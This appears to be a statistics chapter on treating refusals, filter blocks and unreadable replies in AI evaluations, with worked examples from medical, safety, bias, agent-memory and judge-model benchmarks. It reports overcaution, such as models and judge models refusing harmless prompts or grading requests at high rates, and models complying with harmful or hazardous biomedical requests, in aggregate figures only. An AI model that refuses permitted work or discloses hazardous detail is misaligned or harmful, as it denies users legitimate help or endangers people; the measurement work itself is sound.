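The distance between the bounds is the weighted share of unscored outputs:

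upper bound − lower bound = Σ_h W_h × (1 − φ_h)

The gap between the bounds here is 11.4 percentage points. Security tasks contribute 6.0 points, customer accounts 4.0 and office work 1.4. The formula for the gap includes neither the number of runs nor the failure rates, so a larger test would not narrow it. Changing the allocation doesn't narrow it either. The square-root allocation leaves 27% of all runs unscored instead of 11%, because it assigns more runs to security tasks. But the evaluator computes the bounds within each stratum and then applies the stratum weights, which again gives 2.29% and 13.69%.

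The upper bound counts every unscored office task as a failure, which is unlikely, so it is often too pessimistic to use alone. An evaluator can instead calculate how much more often unscored runs would have to fail than scored runs to change a decision. Suppose the agent passes the test if its failure rate is below 5%. If unscored runs fail k times as often as scored runs in the same stratum, the overall rate is 2.29% + k × 1.41%, which reaches 5% when k is about 1.9. The evaluator then has to judge whether runs stopped by a filter could have been nearly twice as likely to fail as scored runs in the same stratum, which is easier than estimating their exact failure rate.

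### "Every completed run"

Worst-case bounds are most informative when few outputs are missing. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that models try to break into. OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded "in every completed run". An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, while GPT-6.2 Astra finished and solved all 12. Constantin (2026) gives the same count for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

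The bounds for GPT-6 Astra are therefore 11/12 and 12/12, or 92% and 100%. The small number of runs is a bigger source of uncertainty. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the true success rate is 76%. The limit would be 78% if the twelfth run had succeeded and 66% if it had failed. At any of these rates, the model can usually break into this network.

The evaluator still needs to publish the number of incomplete runs and the reason for each. If a run counted as complete only when the model solved the task, a model that succeeded once and got stuck 11 times would have succeeded in "every completed run".

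UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test. This removes a common cause of unscored outputs, but the results do not describe the public versions.

### Two medical benchmarks with different rules

*JMed48k* and *AusClinBench* both measure medical knowledge, but they treat unreadable replies differently. *JMed48k* tests 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions and counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. If it excluded them from the score, a model that answered only the 90 easiest of 100 questions and got 81 right would score 90%, while one that answered all 100 and got 85 right would score 85%.

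*JMed48k* excludes 93 questions that the Japanese health ministry withdrew or for which it published no usable answer. The same questions are excluded for every model, so these exclusions don't reward a model for leaving questions unanswered.

*AusClinBench* excludes both failed calls and unreadable replies from its scores. A rate limit or a broken connection doesn't show whether a model knows the Australian rules on vaccines or prescriptions. The case for excluding unreadable replies is weaker, since the benchmark describes them as real model behaviour. It reports them separately and does not rerun the questions.

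The rule for missing answers makes little difference to the published scores. Claude Fable 5 got 111 of 135 scored answers right, or 82.2%. Counting its two unreadable replies as wrong gives 111 of 137, or 81.0%, and counting them as right gives 82.5%. The confidence interval of 74.9% to 87.8% is far wider than the difference between these scores.

The two benchmarks are closer on refusals than on unreadable replies. *AusClinBench* offers each model an explicit way to decline and never scores a declined question as correct. It reports declines separately from wrong answers because a medical product can pass a declined question to a person, whereas a confident error gives no warning. The next table shows how much this distinction matters for models that decline often:

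| Model | Declined | Correct, of all scored questions | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20.4% | 54.7% | 68.8% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7% | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 0.7% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 scores below Mistral Large on all questions, but above it when each model is scored only on the questions it answered. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 also switch order between the two scores. Haiku may have declined some questions because of the test set-up, since *AusClinBench* ran it through a different service from the other three models.

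*AusClinBench* gives no score when many replies are missing. It dropped Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty, and any score would have rested on "a biased subset of items". Counting the empty replies as wrong would have produced a score, but it might not have been meaningful. The same model answered all 600 prompts in EnigmaForge, so the empty replies may have had more to do with how *AusClinBench* accessed the model than with the model's medical knowledge.

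In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) combine the two rules by counting invalid replies as wrong and leaving technical failures as missing. Their benchmark tests whether models can recognise an object from its outline in an image of a fogged mirror. To compare two models, they use only the 498 of 500 images for which both models had a score on every related question. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 79.3% of the objects and GPT-6 Luna 51.6%. The two excluded images could change either score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

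This combination works well if the evaluator can tell a model's error from a technical one. A block by the provider's filter is harder to classify, because the user gets no answer even though the model may know it. Whatever rule the evaluator chooses, publishing the counts lets readers apply a different one. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, similarly marks the tests that produced no estimate instead of including them in a single score.

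### When training changes which questions a model answers

Missing outputs are especially a problem for comparisons when the change being tested also affects which outputs go missing. MIRROR's safeguard probably had only a small effect on which outputs went missing. Counting missing outputs as failures raised both failure rates by amounts consistent with about 17% of outputs missing without the safeguard and 20% with it, assuming every model lost the same share.

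Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found much larger differences. They trained five models to write in a warmer style and also made colder versions of two of them. They tested each version on factual and medical questions and used a second model to grade the answers. The version published in Nature, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), reports that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that they reworded as everyday questions about a relative.

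The 2025 version lists how often each model refused. These are the refusals among 14,000 MedQA prompts:

| Model | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Llama-8B | 708 | 56 | not trained |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 35 | not trained |
| Mistral-Small | 60 | 91 | not trained |
| Qwen-32B | 32 | 64 | 20 |

Ibrahim and colleagues dropped these refusals before comparing error rates. For Llama-70B, this removed 4.5% of the original model's outputs but only 0.4% of the warm model's. If the original model tended to refuse harder questions, its error rate excludes many that the warm model's error rate includes. Both versions received the same prompts, but the training helped determine which ones stayed in the comparison. Statisticians call this selection on an outcome of the treatment.

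Suppose warmth training had made Llama-70B more willing to answer and changed nothing else. Both versions get 20% of ordinary questions wrong, and the warm version gets 60% wrong on the 583 extra questions that it answers and the original refuses. The error rates are invented, but the refusal counts are real:

| | Original | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10,694 | 10,927 |
| Wrong | 2,673 | 3,023 |
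| Refused | 633 | 50 |
| Accuracy, refusals dropped | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | 76.4% | 78.0% |

Warmth training seems to have made the model less accurate if refusals are dropped, but more accurate if they are counted as wrong. The warm version gives 233 more right answers and 350 more wrong ones than the original. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong medical answer is compared with a refusal, which neither accuracy figure measures.

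Reweighting by topic would not solve the problem if the refused questions are much harder than the answered ones on the same topic, as they are in this example.

Unlike a medical trial, an AI evaluation can give the same question to both versions and compare only the questions that both answer. In the example, both versions get 20% of those wrong, so the comparison correctly finds no difference. But it leaves out the 583 questions on which the training changed the model's behaviour most. Ibrahim and colleagues used both tests on matched prompts and regressions on all answers that remained after filtering.

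Dropping refusals can't explain the paper's main result. Dropping a share of a model's outputs can change its error rate by at most that share. The refusals of the original and warm versions add up to about 5% of the prompts for the two Llama models, and about 1% or less for the other three models. If refusals were spread evenly over the wordings of the questions, dropping them could account for at most 2.5 of the 8.6 points on MedQA.

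Training a model to be warm may affect how accurately its refusals are counted. Ibrahim and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI". A warm model could decline in gentler words that the search would miss. It could also write "I can't imagine how hard this is" and then answer the question in full, and the search would count that answer as a refusal.

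In a separate test in the same study, the original and warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates. But the original and warm Llama models refused ordinary medical questions at different rates, so an evaluator has to compare refusal rates on the questions used for the main result. For questions about conspiracy theories, Ibrahim and colleagues reversed their rule and counted refusals as correct.

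## A safety audit in which refusal is the result, and what reweighting corrects

Ibrahim and colleagues dropped refusals of medical questions because they wanted to compare answers. A safety audit has to keep refusals, because whether a refusal is right or wrong depends on the prompt. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight language models refuse harmless prompts and comply with harmful ones. They ran these publicly downloadable models directly, so no provider's filter could block a prompt.

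### Separate rates for harmless and harmful prompts

The prompts came from four existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Mostly harmless requests that look dangerous | 655 | 80,359 |
| ToxiGen | Statements about 13 demographic groups, half of them toxic | 125,672 | 125,279 |
| XSTest | Safe prompts and similar unsafe ones | 200 | 250 |
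| BOLD | Text openings about people, drawn from Wikipedia | 0 | 7,201 |

With 21 models, this makes about 7.1 million replies. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas then computed two rates:

over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ harmless prompts

harmful compliance rate = unsafe replies to harmful prompts ÷ harmful prompts

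In the second rate, a refusal counts as safe. The judge had to choose one of the three labels for every reply, so the audit has no category for unscored outputs. These are the results for five models on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
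| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

An overall refusal rate would make Airavata look like the most cautious model, but it complied with more harmful prompts than three of the other models. Because 99% of OR-Bench prompts are harmless, almost all the refusals counted in an overall rate would be mistaken.

Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no correlation between the two rates across models (r = −0.03) and call this their most fundamental result. It depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, so models that refuse more harmless prompts do tend to comply with fewer harmful ones. (The results table has 22 models, one more than the paper counts.)

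The tradeoff is easier to see in a single model before and after training. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version, the average rate of unsafe replies on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. An audit that measured only unsafe replies would have given this version a nearly perfect score.

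The harmful compliance rate also depends on the judge. When Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the grading with Qwen-2.5-32B, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found unsafe replies to 0.11% of harmful prompts and the other to 1.12%. A person then reviewed 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, reportedly agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those figures can't both be right, because the reviewer could agree with at most one judge in each case.

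### Adjusting refusal rates for the mix of prompts

Comparing refusal rates between demographic groups raises another problem. If a benchmark has more toxic prompts about one group than about another, models will probably refuse more prompts about the first group even if they treat both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore compute what a group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same toxic share as the whole benchmark:

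adjusted rate = p × (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts) + (1 − p) × (refusal rate on its benign prompts)

Here p is the toxic share of the benchmark, which is 50.1% for ToxiGen. In an invented example with p = 50%, a model refuses 30% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign prompts about each of two groups. Toxic prompts make up 60% of the prompts about the first group and 40% of those about the second. The raw refusal rates are 22% and 18%, but both adjusted rates are 20%.

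The difference between the raw and the adjusted rate simplifies to

gap = (group's toxic share − p) × (refusal rate on its toxic prompts − refusal rate on its benign prompts)

On ToxiGen, the largest gap in the paper's table is 1.16 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. (The text also mentions a gap of 2.16 points for Teuken-7B, but the largest value for that model in the table is 0.88.) The formula doesn't support the table caption's description of a positive gap as over-protection of the group, because the gap is zero for any group with an average toxic share, even if the model refuses prompts about that group twice as often as prompts about others. To look for unequal treatment, a reader has to compare the adjusted rates themselves.

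The arithmetic is the same as in post-stratification, but Al Hasan and Biswas correct for how the benchmark's creators distributed toxic prompts among groups, while the earlier examples correct for missing outputs. Their weights are also meant for comparing groups, which only requires using the same p for all of them. If the two refusal rates are the same for every group, 50.1% works as well as any other common value. Estimating how often users meet a refusal requires a p that matches real use. If 1% of real prompts were toxic, the model in the invented example would refuse 10.2% of prompts instead of 20%.

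Both methods also depend on how the prompts are divided into strata. If the toxic prompts about one group are more extreme than those about another, dividing them into "toxic" and "benign" doesn't make the groups comparable.

Rates within a single stratum need no such adjustment. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of all benign ToxiGen prompts, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Al Hasan and Biswas's table gives little support to their further conclusion that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Airavata has its highest harmful compliance rate, 8.99%, on prompts about mental disability, but no disability group has the highest rate outright for any other model. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, mental disability has the lowest rate of the 13 groups.

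### Refusals in a test for biased answers

An auditor who looks for bias in the text of answers may miss unequal refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which would remove this difference.

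Including the refusals made the result more misleading. One scoring method counts words from a list of biased terms. Among answers alone, its average score was 2.16 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, because polite refusals contain few words from the list and North Koreans got fewer answers. This made the bias against North Koreans look smaller.

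Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group next to the bias among answers. Refusals can be miscounted, though. In a second set of prompts, they found 91 refusals, but their original search matched only the straight apostrophe in "can't" and missed 20 with a curly one. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. Correcting the search raised the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76.

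### Refusals as failures or passes in MemRiskBench

*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether agents misuse what they have stored in memory. It has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks. For instance, leakage episodes test whether the agent reveals one user's information to another, and constraint episodes test whether it still obeys an instruction such as "do not send" many turns later.

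By default, an agent that refuses to act fails the episode. Jiang and colleagues also compute a variant that counts refusals as passes in the leakage and constraint episodes, where refusing is the safe choice. The paper gives the default pass rates and leaves the re-scored ones to its online repository, but the default results set limits on how much the variant can change. The last column assumes that every failure in the two categories was a refusal:

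| Model | Leakage passes | Constraint passes | Other passes (of 72) | Total, refusals fail | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 24 | 46 | 71 (59%) | 94 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 22 | 50 | 78 (65%) | 98 (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 22 | 56 | 81 (68%) | 104 (87%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 22 | 56 | 87 (73%) | 104 (87%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 21 | 58 | 89 (74%) | 106 (88%) |

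Qwen2.5-1.5B fails 23 of 24 leakage episodes. It is the most dangerous of the five models on this risk if it revealed another user's data in all 23, but it leaked nothing if all 23 were refusals. Counting those refusals as passes would raise its total to 94 passes and put it ahead of Phi-3.5-mini, unless at least five of Phi's failures in these categories were also refusals.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. An agent that refused everything would be useless, but it would pass 48 of 120 episodes under the variant, compared with none under the default. As Eisner points out about EnigmaForge, a benchmark that counts refusals as failures also ranks models by how often their prompts get through the filter.

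### The deployed system and the underlying model

When a provider's filter blocks a prompt, the correct score depends on what the failure rate should describe. If it should describe the deployed system, meaning the model together with its filters, the block is a safe result because the user doesn't get a dangerous answer. But the rate may be meant to describe the underlying model, for example because some customers will get access with fewer restrictions. The output is then missing, because the evaluator can't see what the model would have done.

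Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, calculate the failure rate with and without blocked requests. They sent 480 requests for hazardous biomedical information to each of five deployed systems. The provider blocked requests only to GPT-5.6 Sol, 93 in all, and that system disclosed detailed technical information in 103 replies. Its failure rate as deployed is 103/480, or 21.5%. Without the blocked requests, it is 103/387, or 26.6%.

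The 26.6% describes the underlying model only if blocked requests would have produced failures as often as the others. Without that assumption, the model's rate could be anywhere from 21.5% to 40.8%. Post-stratification by topic might give a different figure, but it requires the number of blocked requests in each topic, and Zhu and colleagues publish only the number of disclosures. If the blocks were spread evenly over the six topics, the post-stratified estimate would also be 26.6%. If instead 70 were in pathogen biology and 23 in synthetic biology, where the system disclosed details in zero and five of 80 requests respectively, the estimate would be 21.9%, because the blocked requests would belong to topics with few failures.

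Recording the source of each refusal lets readers compute the refusal rate with or without provider blocks. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts a block by Microsoft's Azure filter as a refusal but flags it separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports refusals by the model, blocks by the provider and runs that went ahead as shares of the same total. Its pass rate includes only runs that returned a valid decision.

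*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, shows why this record is useful. Nineteen models were given the same prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy code, so *RefusalBench* attributes them to how the evaluator accessed the models rather than to the models themselves. Here too, a model's refusal rate on dangerous prompts was a poor guide to how it treated harmless ones. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but they refused anywhere from 3% to 91% of harmless ones.

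In the invented test with 3,000 agent runs, suppose the provider's filter stopped all 180 unscored security runs and would stop them in deployment too. The other 162 unscored runs ended in crashes unrelated to the product. For the deployed system, the blocked runs count as safe, so the failure rate on security tasks is 24/300, or 8%. The crashed runs remain missing data. The weighted overall rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.5%, compared with the 3.7% that post-stratification gives for the underlying agent. Users may reword a blocked request and try again, so a rate per attempt can understate how often they eventually cause a failure.

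A block is unsafe if the user needs an answer. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models support people in a mental health crisis, and scores blank replies as zero. Claude Fable 5 left 7.5% of replies blank and Claude Fable 5.1 left 1.7%. The newer model scored higher when blanks counted as zero (0.716 against 0.694), but lower when they were left out (0.728 against 0.753) and on the 668 conversations that both models answered. It was more likely to reply, but its replies met fewer of the criteria that clinicians had set.

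### The error that post-stratification leaves

Post-stratification corrects the failure rate of the underlying model for differences in response rates between strata. To find the error that remains, let s_h be the failure rate among scored outputs in stratum h, and u_h the rate at which unscored outputs in that stratum would have failed.

1. The true failure rate in the stratum is φ_h s_h + (1 − φ_h) u_h.
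2. Post-stratification uses s_h in its place.
3. The estimate for the stratum is therefore off by s_h − φ_h s_h − (1 − φ_h) u_h, which equals (1 − φ_h)(s_h − u_h).
4. Adding up the strata with their weights gives the bias of the overall estimate:

bias = Σ_h W_h × (1 − φ_h) × (s_h − u_h)

The bias is zero if scored and unscored outputs fail equally often in every stratum (the missing-at-random assumption). If the unscored outputs would have failed more often, the bias is negative and the system looks safer than it is.

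In the agent test, security tasks have a weight of 0.10, a response rate of 40% and a 20% failure rate among scored runs. If the unscored runs would have failed 50% of the time, the post-stratified estimate has a bias of 0.10 × 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.018. The true overall failure rate would then be 5.5%, but the estimate would still be 3.7%.

The complete-case rate of 2.58% is 2.92 percentage points below this true rate. Post-stratification removes 1.12 points of the error. The other 1.80 points come from differences between scored and unscored runs within the security stratum, which reweighting the strata cannot reveal.

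Post-stratification can increase the error if the two parts have opposite signs. Suppose none of the unscored security runs would have failed. The true rate is then 2.5%, which is much closer to the complete-case rate of 2.58% than to the post-stratified 3.7%. In this example, complete-case analysis is more accurate whenever fewer than about 11% of the unscored security runs would have failed.

The evaluator cannot estimate u_h from the scored outputs alone, and so has to recover some of the missing outputs or reason about why they are missing. López-Ávila and colleagues describe a case where the missing items probably differ from the rest. They needed examples of refusals to train their model, and their first attempt to generate them failed for 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%. Dropping these prompts would have been simplest, but they may be the hardest to refuse. Retrying with stronger instructions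 reduced the number of failures to 79.

### Dividing a stratum further

Sometimes finer strata can remove the remaining bias. Suppose the security stratum contains two types of task, inspecting a network and changing its settings:

| Security tasks | Runs sent | Scored outputs | Failures observed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a network | 160 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Changing its settings | 140 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
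| All | 300 | 120 | 24 | 20% |

If outputs are missing at random within each type, the 60 unscored inspection runs would have had 6 failures and the 120 unscored runs that change settings would have had 84. That is 90 failures in 180 runs, the 50% assumed above. Post-stratification with the two types as separate strata gives security tasks a failure rate of (160 × 10% + 140 × 70%) ÷ 300 = 38%, and the overall estimate becomes 5.5%.

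The finer division raises the standard error from 0.44 to 0.56 percentage points, because the estimate now gives a lot of weight to 20 scored outputs. That increase is small compared with the 1.8-point bias the division removes. Dividing by something unrelated to failure, such as the day of the run, would usually reduce precision without removing any bias.

As with inverse-probability weighting, a stratum variable is useful only if it predicts both missing scores and failures. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 left 7.7% of replies blank when the user's stated intent was harmful and 7.0% when it was borderline. Strata based on intent would therefore have almost equal response rates, and reweighting by them would change little. The share of blanks varied much more by type of crisis, from zero for eating disorders to 34% for conversations in which the user grows increasingly agitated.

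The evaluator should choose the strata before seeing the failure rates. In the agent test, the same 3,000 runs give a failure rate of 3.7% with three strata and 5.5% with four, so someone who tried several sets of strata could pick the most convenient result.

### Strata without scored outputs

As strata get smaller, some will have no scored outputs. Suppose the evaluator divides the 140 runs that change network settings into ten strata of 14. With a response rate of one in seven, each stratum has a 12% chance of having no scored outputs, and there is about a 71% chance that this happens in at least one of the ten.

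Evaluators usually merge an empty stratum with another one. This assumes that both have the same failure rate, so they should choose a stratum with a similar risk of failure, even if its topic is different. If the filter had blocked all 300 security runs in the agent test, merging security with customer accounts would give an overall estimate of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%. But if the blocked runs would have failed 20% of the time, the true rate would be 3.7%.

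When no suitable partner exists, it is better to leave the stratum out of the estimate and publish its weight. The evaluator could report a failure rate of 1.9% on the 90% of tasks outside network security and give no estimate for the rest. Without any assumption about the network security tasks, the overall rate could be from 1.7% to 11.7%.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, offer an alternative for strata that have a few scored outputs. They adapt small area estimation, a group of survey methods for places or groups with few respondents. The estimate for each stratum is a weighted average of its own observed rate and a prediction based on all strata. The observed rate gets the weight

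σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

where d is its sampling variance and σ² is the variance of the true rates around the prediction. If a stratum's observed rate has a standard error of 10 points and true rates typically differ from the prediction by 5 points, the observed rate gets a weight of 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 20%.

Kawano and colleagues tested this on a 10% sample of a benchmark with 9,324 questions in 34 task types. The typical error for a task type fell from 8.2 percentage points without smoothing to 5.9 when they smoothed the estimates and used records of how earlier models had done on each question. The method can also produce an estimate for a stratum with no scored outputs, but they call the reliability of such estimates an open question. It can't remove the bias derived above, because it uses only scored outputs.

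### Where the stratum weights come from

For a fixed list of test prompts, the evaluator can count the prompts in each stratum, so the weights are exact. But they describe only the test, and its creators may have chosen the mix for reasons unrelated to real use. About 0.8% of prompts in OR-Bench are harmful, compared with 50.1% in ToxiGen, and neither figure is an estimate of how often users make harmful requests.

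To estimate a failure rate in real use, the evaluator needs to know the mix of real requests, which usually has to come from a sample of logs. In the agent test, moving one percentage point of weight from office work to network security raises the estimate by 0.19 points. If security tasks were 5% of real use instead of 10%, the failure rate would be 2.75%, and if they were 15%, it would be 4.65%, with the share of office work adjusted to compensate.

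Even correct weights don't turn test results into real-world rates if the prompts within a stratum are unrepresentative of real requests. For example, a stratum of adversarial prompts about network security measures how the system handles adversarial requests on that topic, but most real requests about network security aren't adversarial.

The purpose of the test can also determine the weights. Kawano and colleagues give every task type equal weight in their benchmark study because they report each type separately. In a second study, which simulates a deployed service, they weight each type of conversation by its share of traffic, so an error counts in proportion to the number of responses it affects.

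### Probability sampling and the PRISM ratings

Post-stratification works best with a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Drawing prompts at random from a benchmark produces one. A probability sample of real conversations is harder to get, because conversations often reach a human grader after a complaint or an automatic flag.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the effect with PRISM, a data set of conversations in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses by 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants also chose the responses they preferred, which they rated 81.7 on average, compared with 54.1 for the rejected ones. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analysed them as if they were random samples.

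The sampling formula implies that participants chose roughly 40% of the responses. The average rating would then be about 65 across all responses and about 61 in the biased sample. Larger samples didn't reduce the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adding a judge model's predicted ratings didn't solve the problem either. The judge's ratings of chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, so they captured little of what made the sample unrepresentative.

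Dividing the sample into chosen and rejected responses removes this bias. Selection is random within each group, so the observed averages are correct, and weighting them by 40% and 60% gives 65 again. Dividing the sample by model and type of conversation, as Kawano and colleagues do for their main results, doesn't remove the bias, because chosen responses are underrepresented within each of those 63 strata.

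PRISM records the participant's choice for every response, including those outside the sample. When a filter blocks some prompts, the evaluator rarely has a variable that explains the missing scores so completely. The evaluator can select prompts at random, but the filter still determines which of them yield a score, and providers seldom publish the filter's criteria.

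## Judge models that refuse to judge

A complete output can still go unscored if the judge model refuses to grade it or gives a verdict that the scoring program cannot read. In the Brazilian safety study *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the judge refused to score two of six safety items. A search of the project's older results found the same refusals in all eight earlier sets. The project's reports now show how many items were used in each average and how often the judge refused.

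A judge model's refusals lower a stratum's response rate, as other refusals do. In the invented agent test, 40% of security runs reach the tested decision. If the judge declines a quarter of those, the response rate falls to 30%. Its refusals also bias the failure rate if it is more likely to decline transcripts that contain a failure. If it declines half of the 24 failed security runs and a tenth of the 96 safe ones, the observed failure rate for security tasks falls from 20% to 12%, and the overall estimate falls from 3.7% to 2.9%.

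Unlike a blocked prompt, a transcript that the judge declined to grade can be graded again. This is usually much faster than sending more prompts, which is what the allocation formulas would suggest. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models give in when a user disagrees with them, kept generation and grading separate for this reason. Generating the transcripts took hours, but regrading about 1,000 of them took minutes.

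### A judge that declined a quarter of the items

Researchers gave 25 judge models from eight companies 880 items to find out whether a judge's verdict depends on how the request is worded. The judges had to check facts, rate a text's coherence, pick the better of two answers, or pick the passage more relevant to a search query. Each judge received every item under two instructions meant to ask the same thing. The researchers also repeated one instruction unchanged, because some judges give different verdicts even on identical prompts.

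The 250 relevance items came from searches about Covid-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of the requests to judge them, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 22 judges from other companies declined none.

For Sonnet, the comparison between the two wordings used 1,000 requests, since each item appeared with the passages in both orders. Sonnet gave 583 readable verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the program could not read. Counting refusals as format errors would give a format error rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 replies that were not refusals, the rate was 22.4%.

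Unreadable replies and blocked requests have different remedies. Sonnet's replies were unreadable 32.7% of the time under one set of instructions and 12.2% under the other, and some of the instructions did not say to answer with the letter only. Evaluators can often fix unreadable replies by forcing the judge to answer in a fixed data format. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 76% of one judge's free-text verdicts were readable. With a fixed format, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. But a fixed format doesn't stop a provider's filter from blocking the request. Providers label blocks differently, so a program that recognises only Anthropic's label would report no refusals for judges from Google.

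The researchers counted an unreadable verdict as a disagreement between the two wordings but left refusals out. If they had treated a refusal as a third kind of verdict, a judge that refused everything would have agreed with itself perfectly. But the wording may affect whether the judge answers at all, so leaving refusals out means selecting on an outcome of the treatment, as with the warmth training described earlier.

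They therefore also computed worst-case bounds, which put the agreement between Sonnet's verdicts across the two wordings at 48.6% to 74.6% of the 500 pairs. The bounds are 26 percentage points apart because the result was unknown for 130 pairs. Across the judges with usable results, rewording reduced agreement on this task by an average of only 3.4 points.

If those 130 pairs are the ones with at least one refusal, then Sonnet's 249 refusals covered both wordings in 119 pairs and only one wording in 11. Its refusals would then have depended mostly on the item's content, and rewording the instruction would have recovered few of the missing verdicts.

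The researchers also repeated the analysis on the 187 relevance items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings. The estimated effect of rewording changed by less than one percentage point for each judge. Using only these items makes the comparison between judges fairer, but it excludes a quarter of the items, probably those on the most sensitive topics.

### Unreadable verdicts in AMEL

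*AMEL* asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. Each model judged the same items both in a fresh conversation and after a series of earlier verdicts. Of 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.1%) were unreadable. The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen3 30B and Opus together produced more than two thirds of the unreadable replies, often by giving conditional answers that began with phrases such as "This depends on".

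The share of unreadable replies was 9.7% in fresh conversations, 6.3% after mostly "no" verdicts, 7.4% after mostly "yes" verdicts and 7.0% after an even mix. Differences this large would almost never arise by chance alone (chi-squared test). They matter because *AMEL* measures the effect of earlier verdicts by comparing conversations that contain them with fresh ones.

*AMEL* attributes most of the difference to Opus but also reports that Opus had similar rates in every condition, so Opus can hardly be the cause. Excluding Opus left the main result unchanged. Excluding Qwen3 30B, which had more unreadable replies, would have been more informative.

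The main result was an average effect of −0.17 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points. (*AMEL* describes this as a shift towards "no", but according to its own formula, all three kinds of history made "yes" more common.) *AMEL* also filled in the unreadable replies to make the effect as small as possible, which gave −0.025, and then as large as possible, which gave −0.32.

The effect has the same sign in both cases, but it could be close to zero or nearly twice the reported size. Both extremes are unlikely because they require the unreadable replies in fresh conversations to lean one way and those in the other conditions to lean the opposite way. The range is wide because the effect is small, and missing 7% of the data would matter much less if earlier verdicts had shifted the answers by 50 points.

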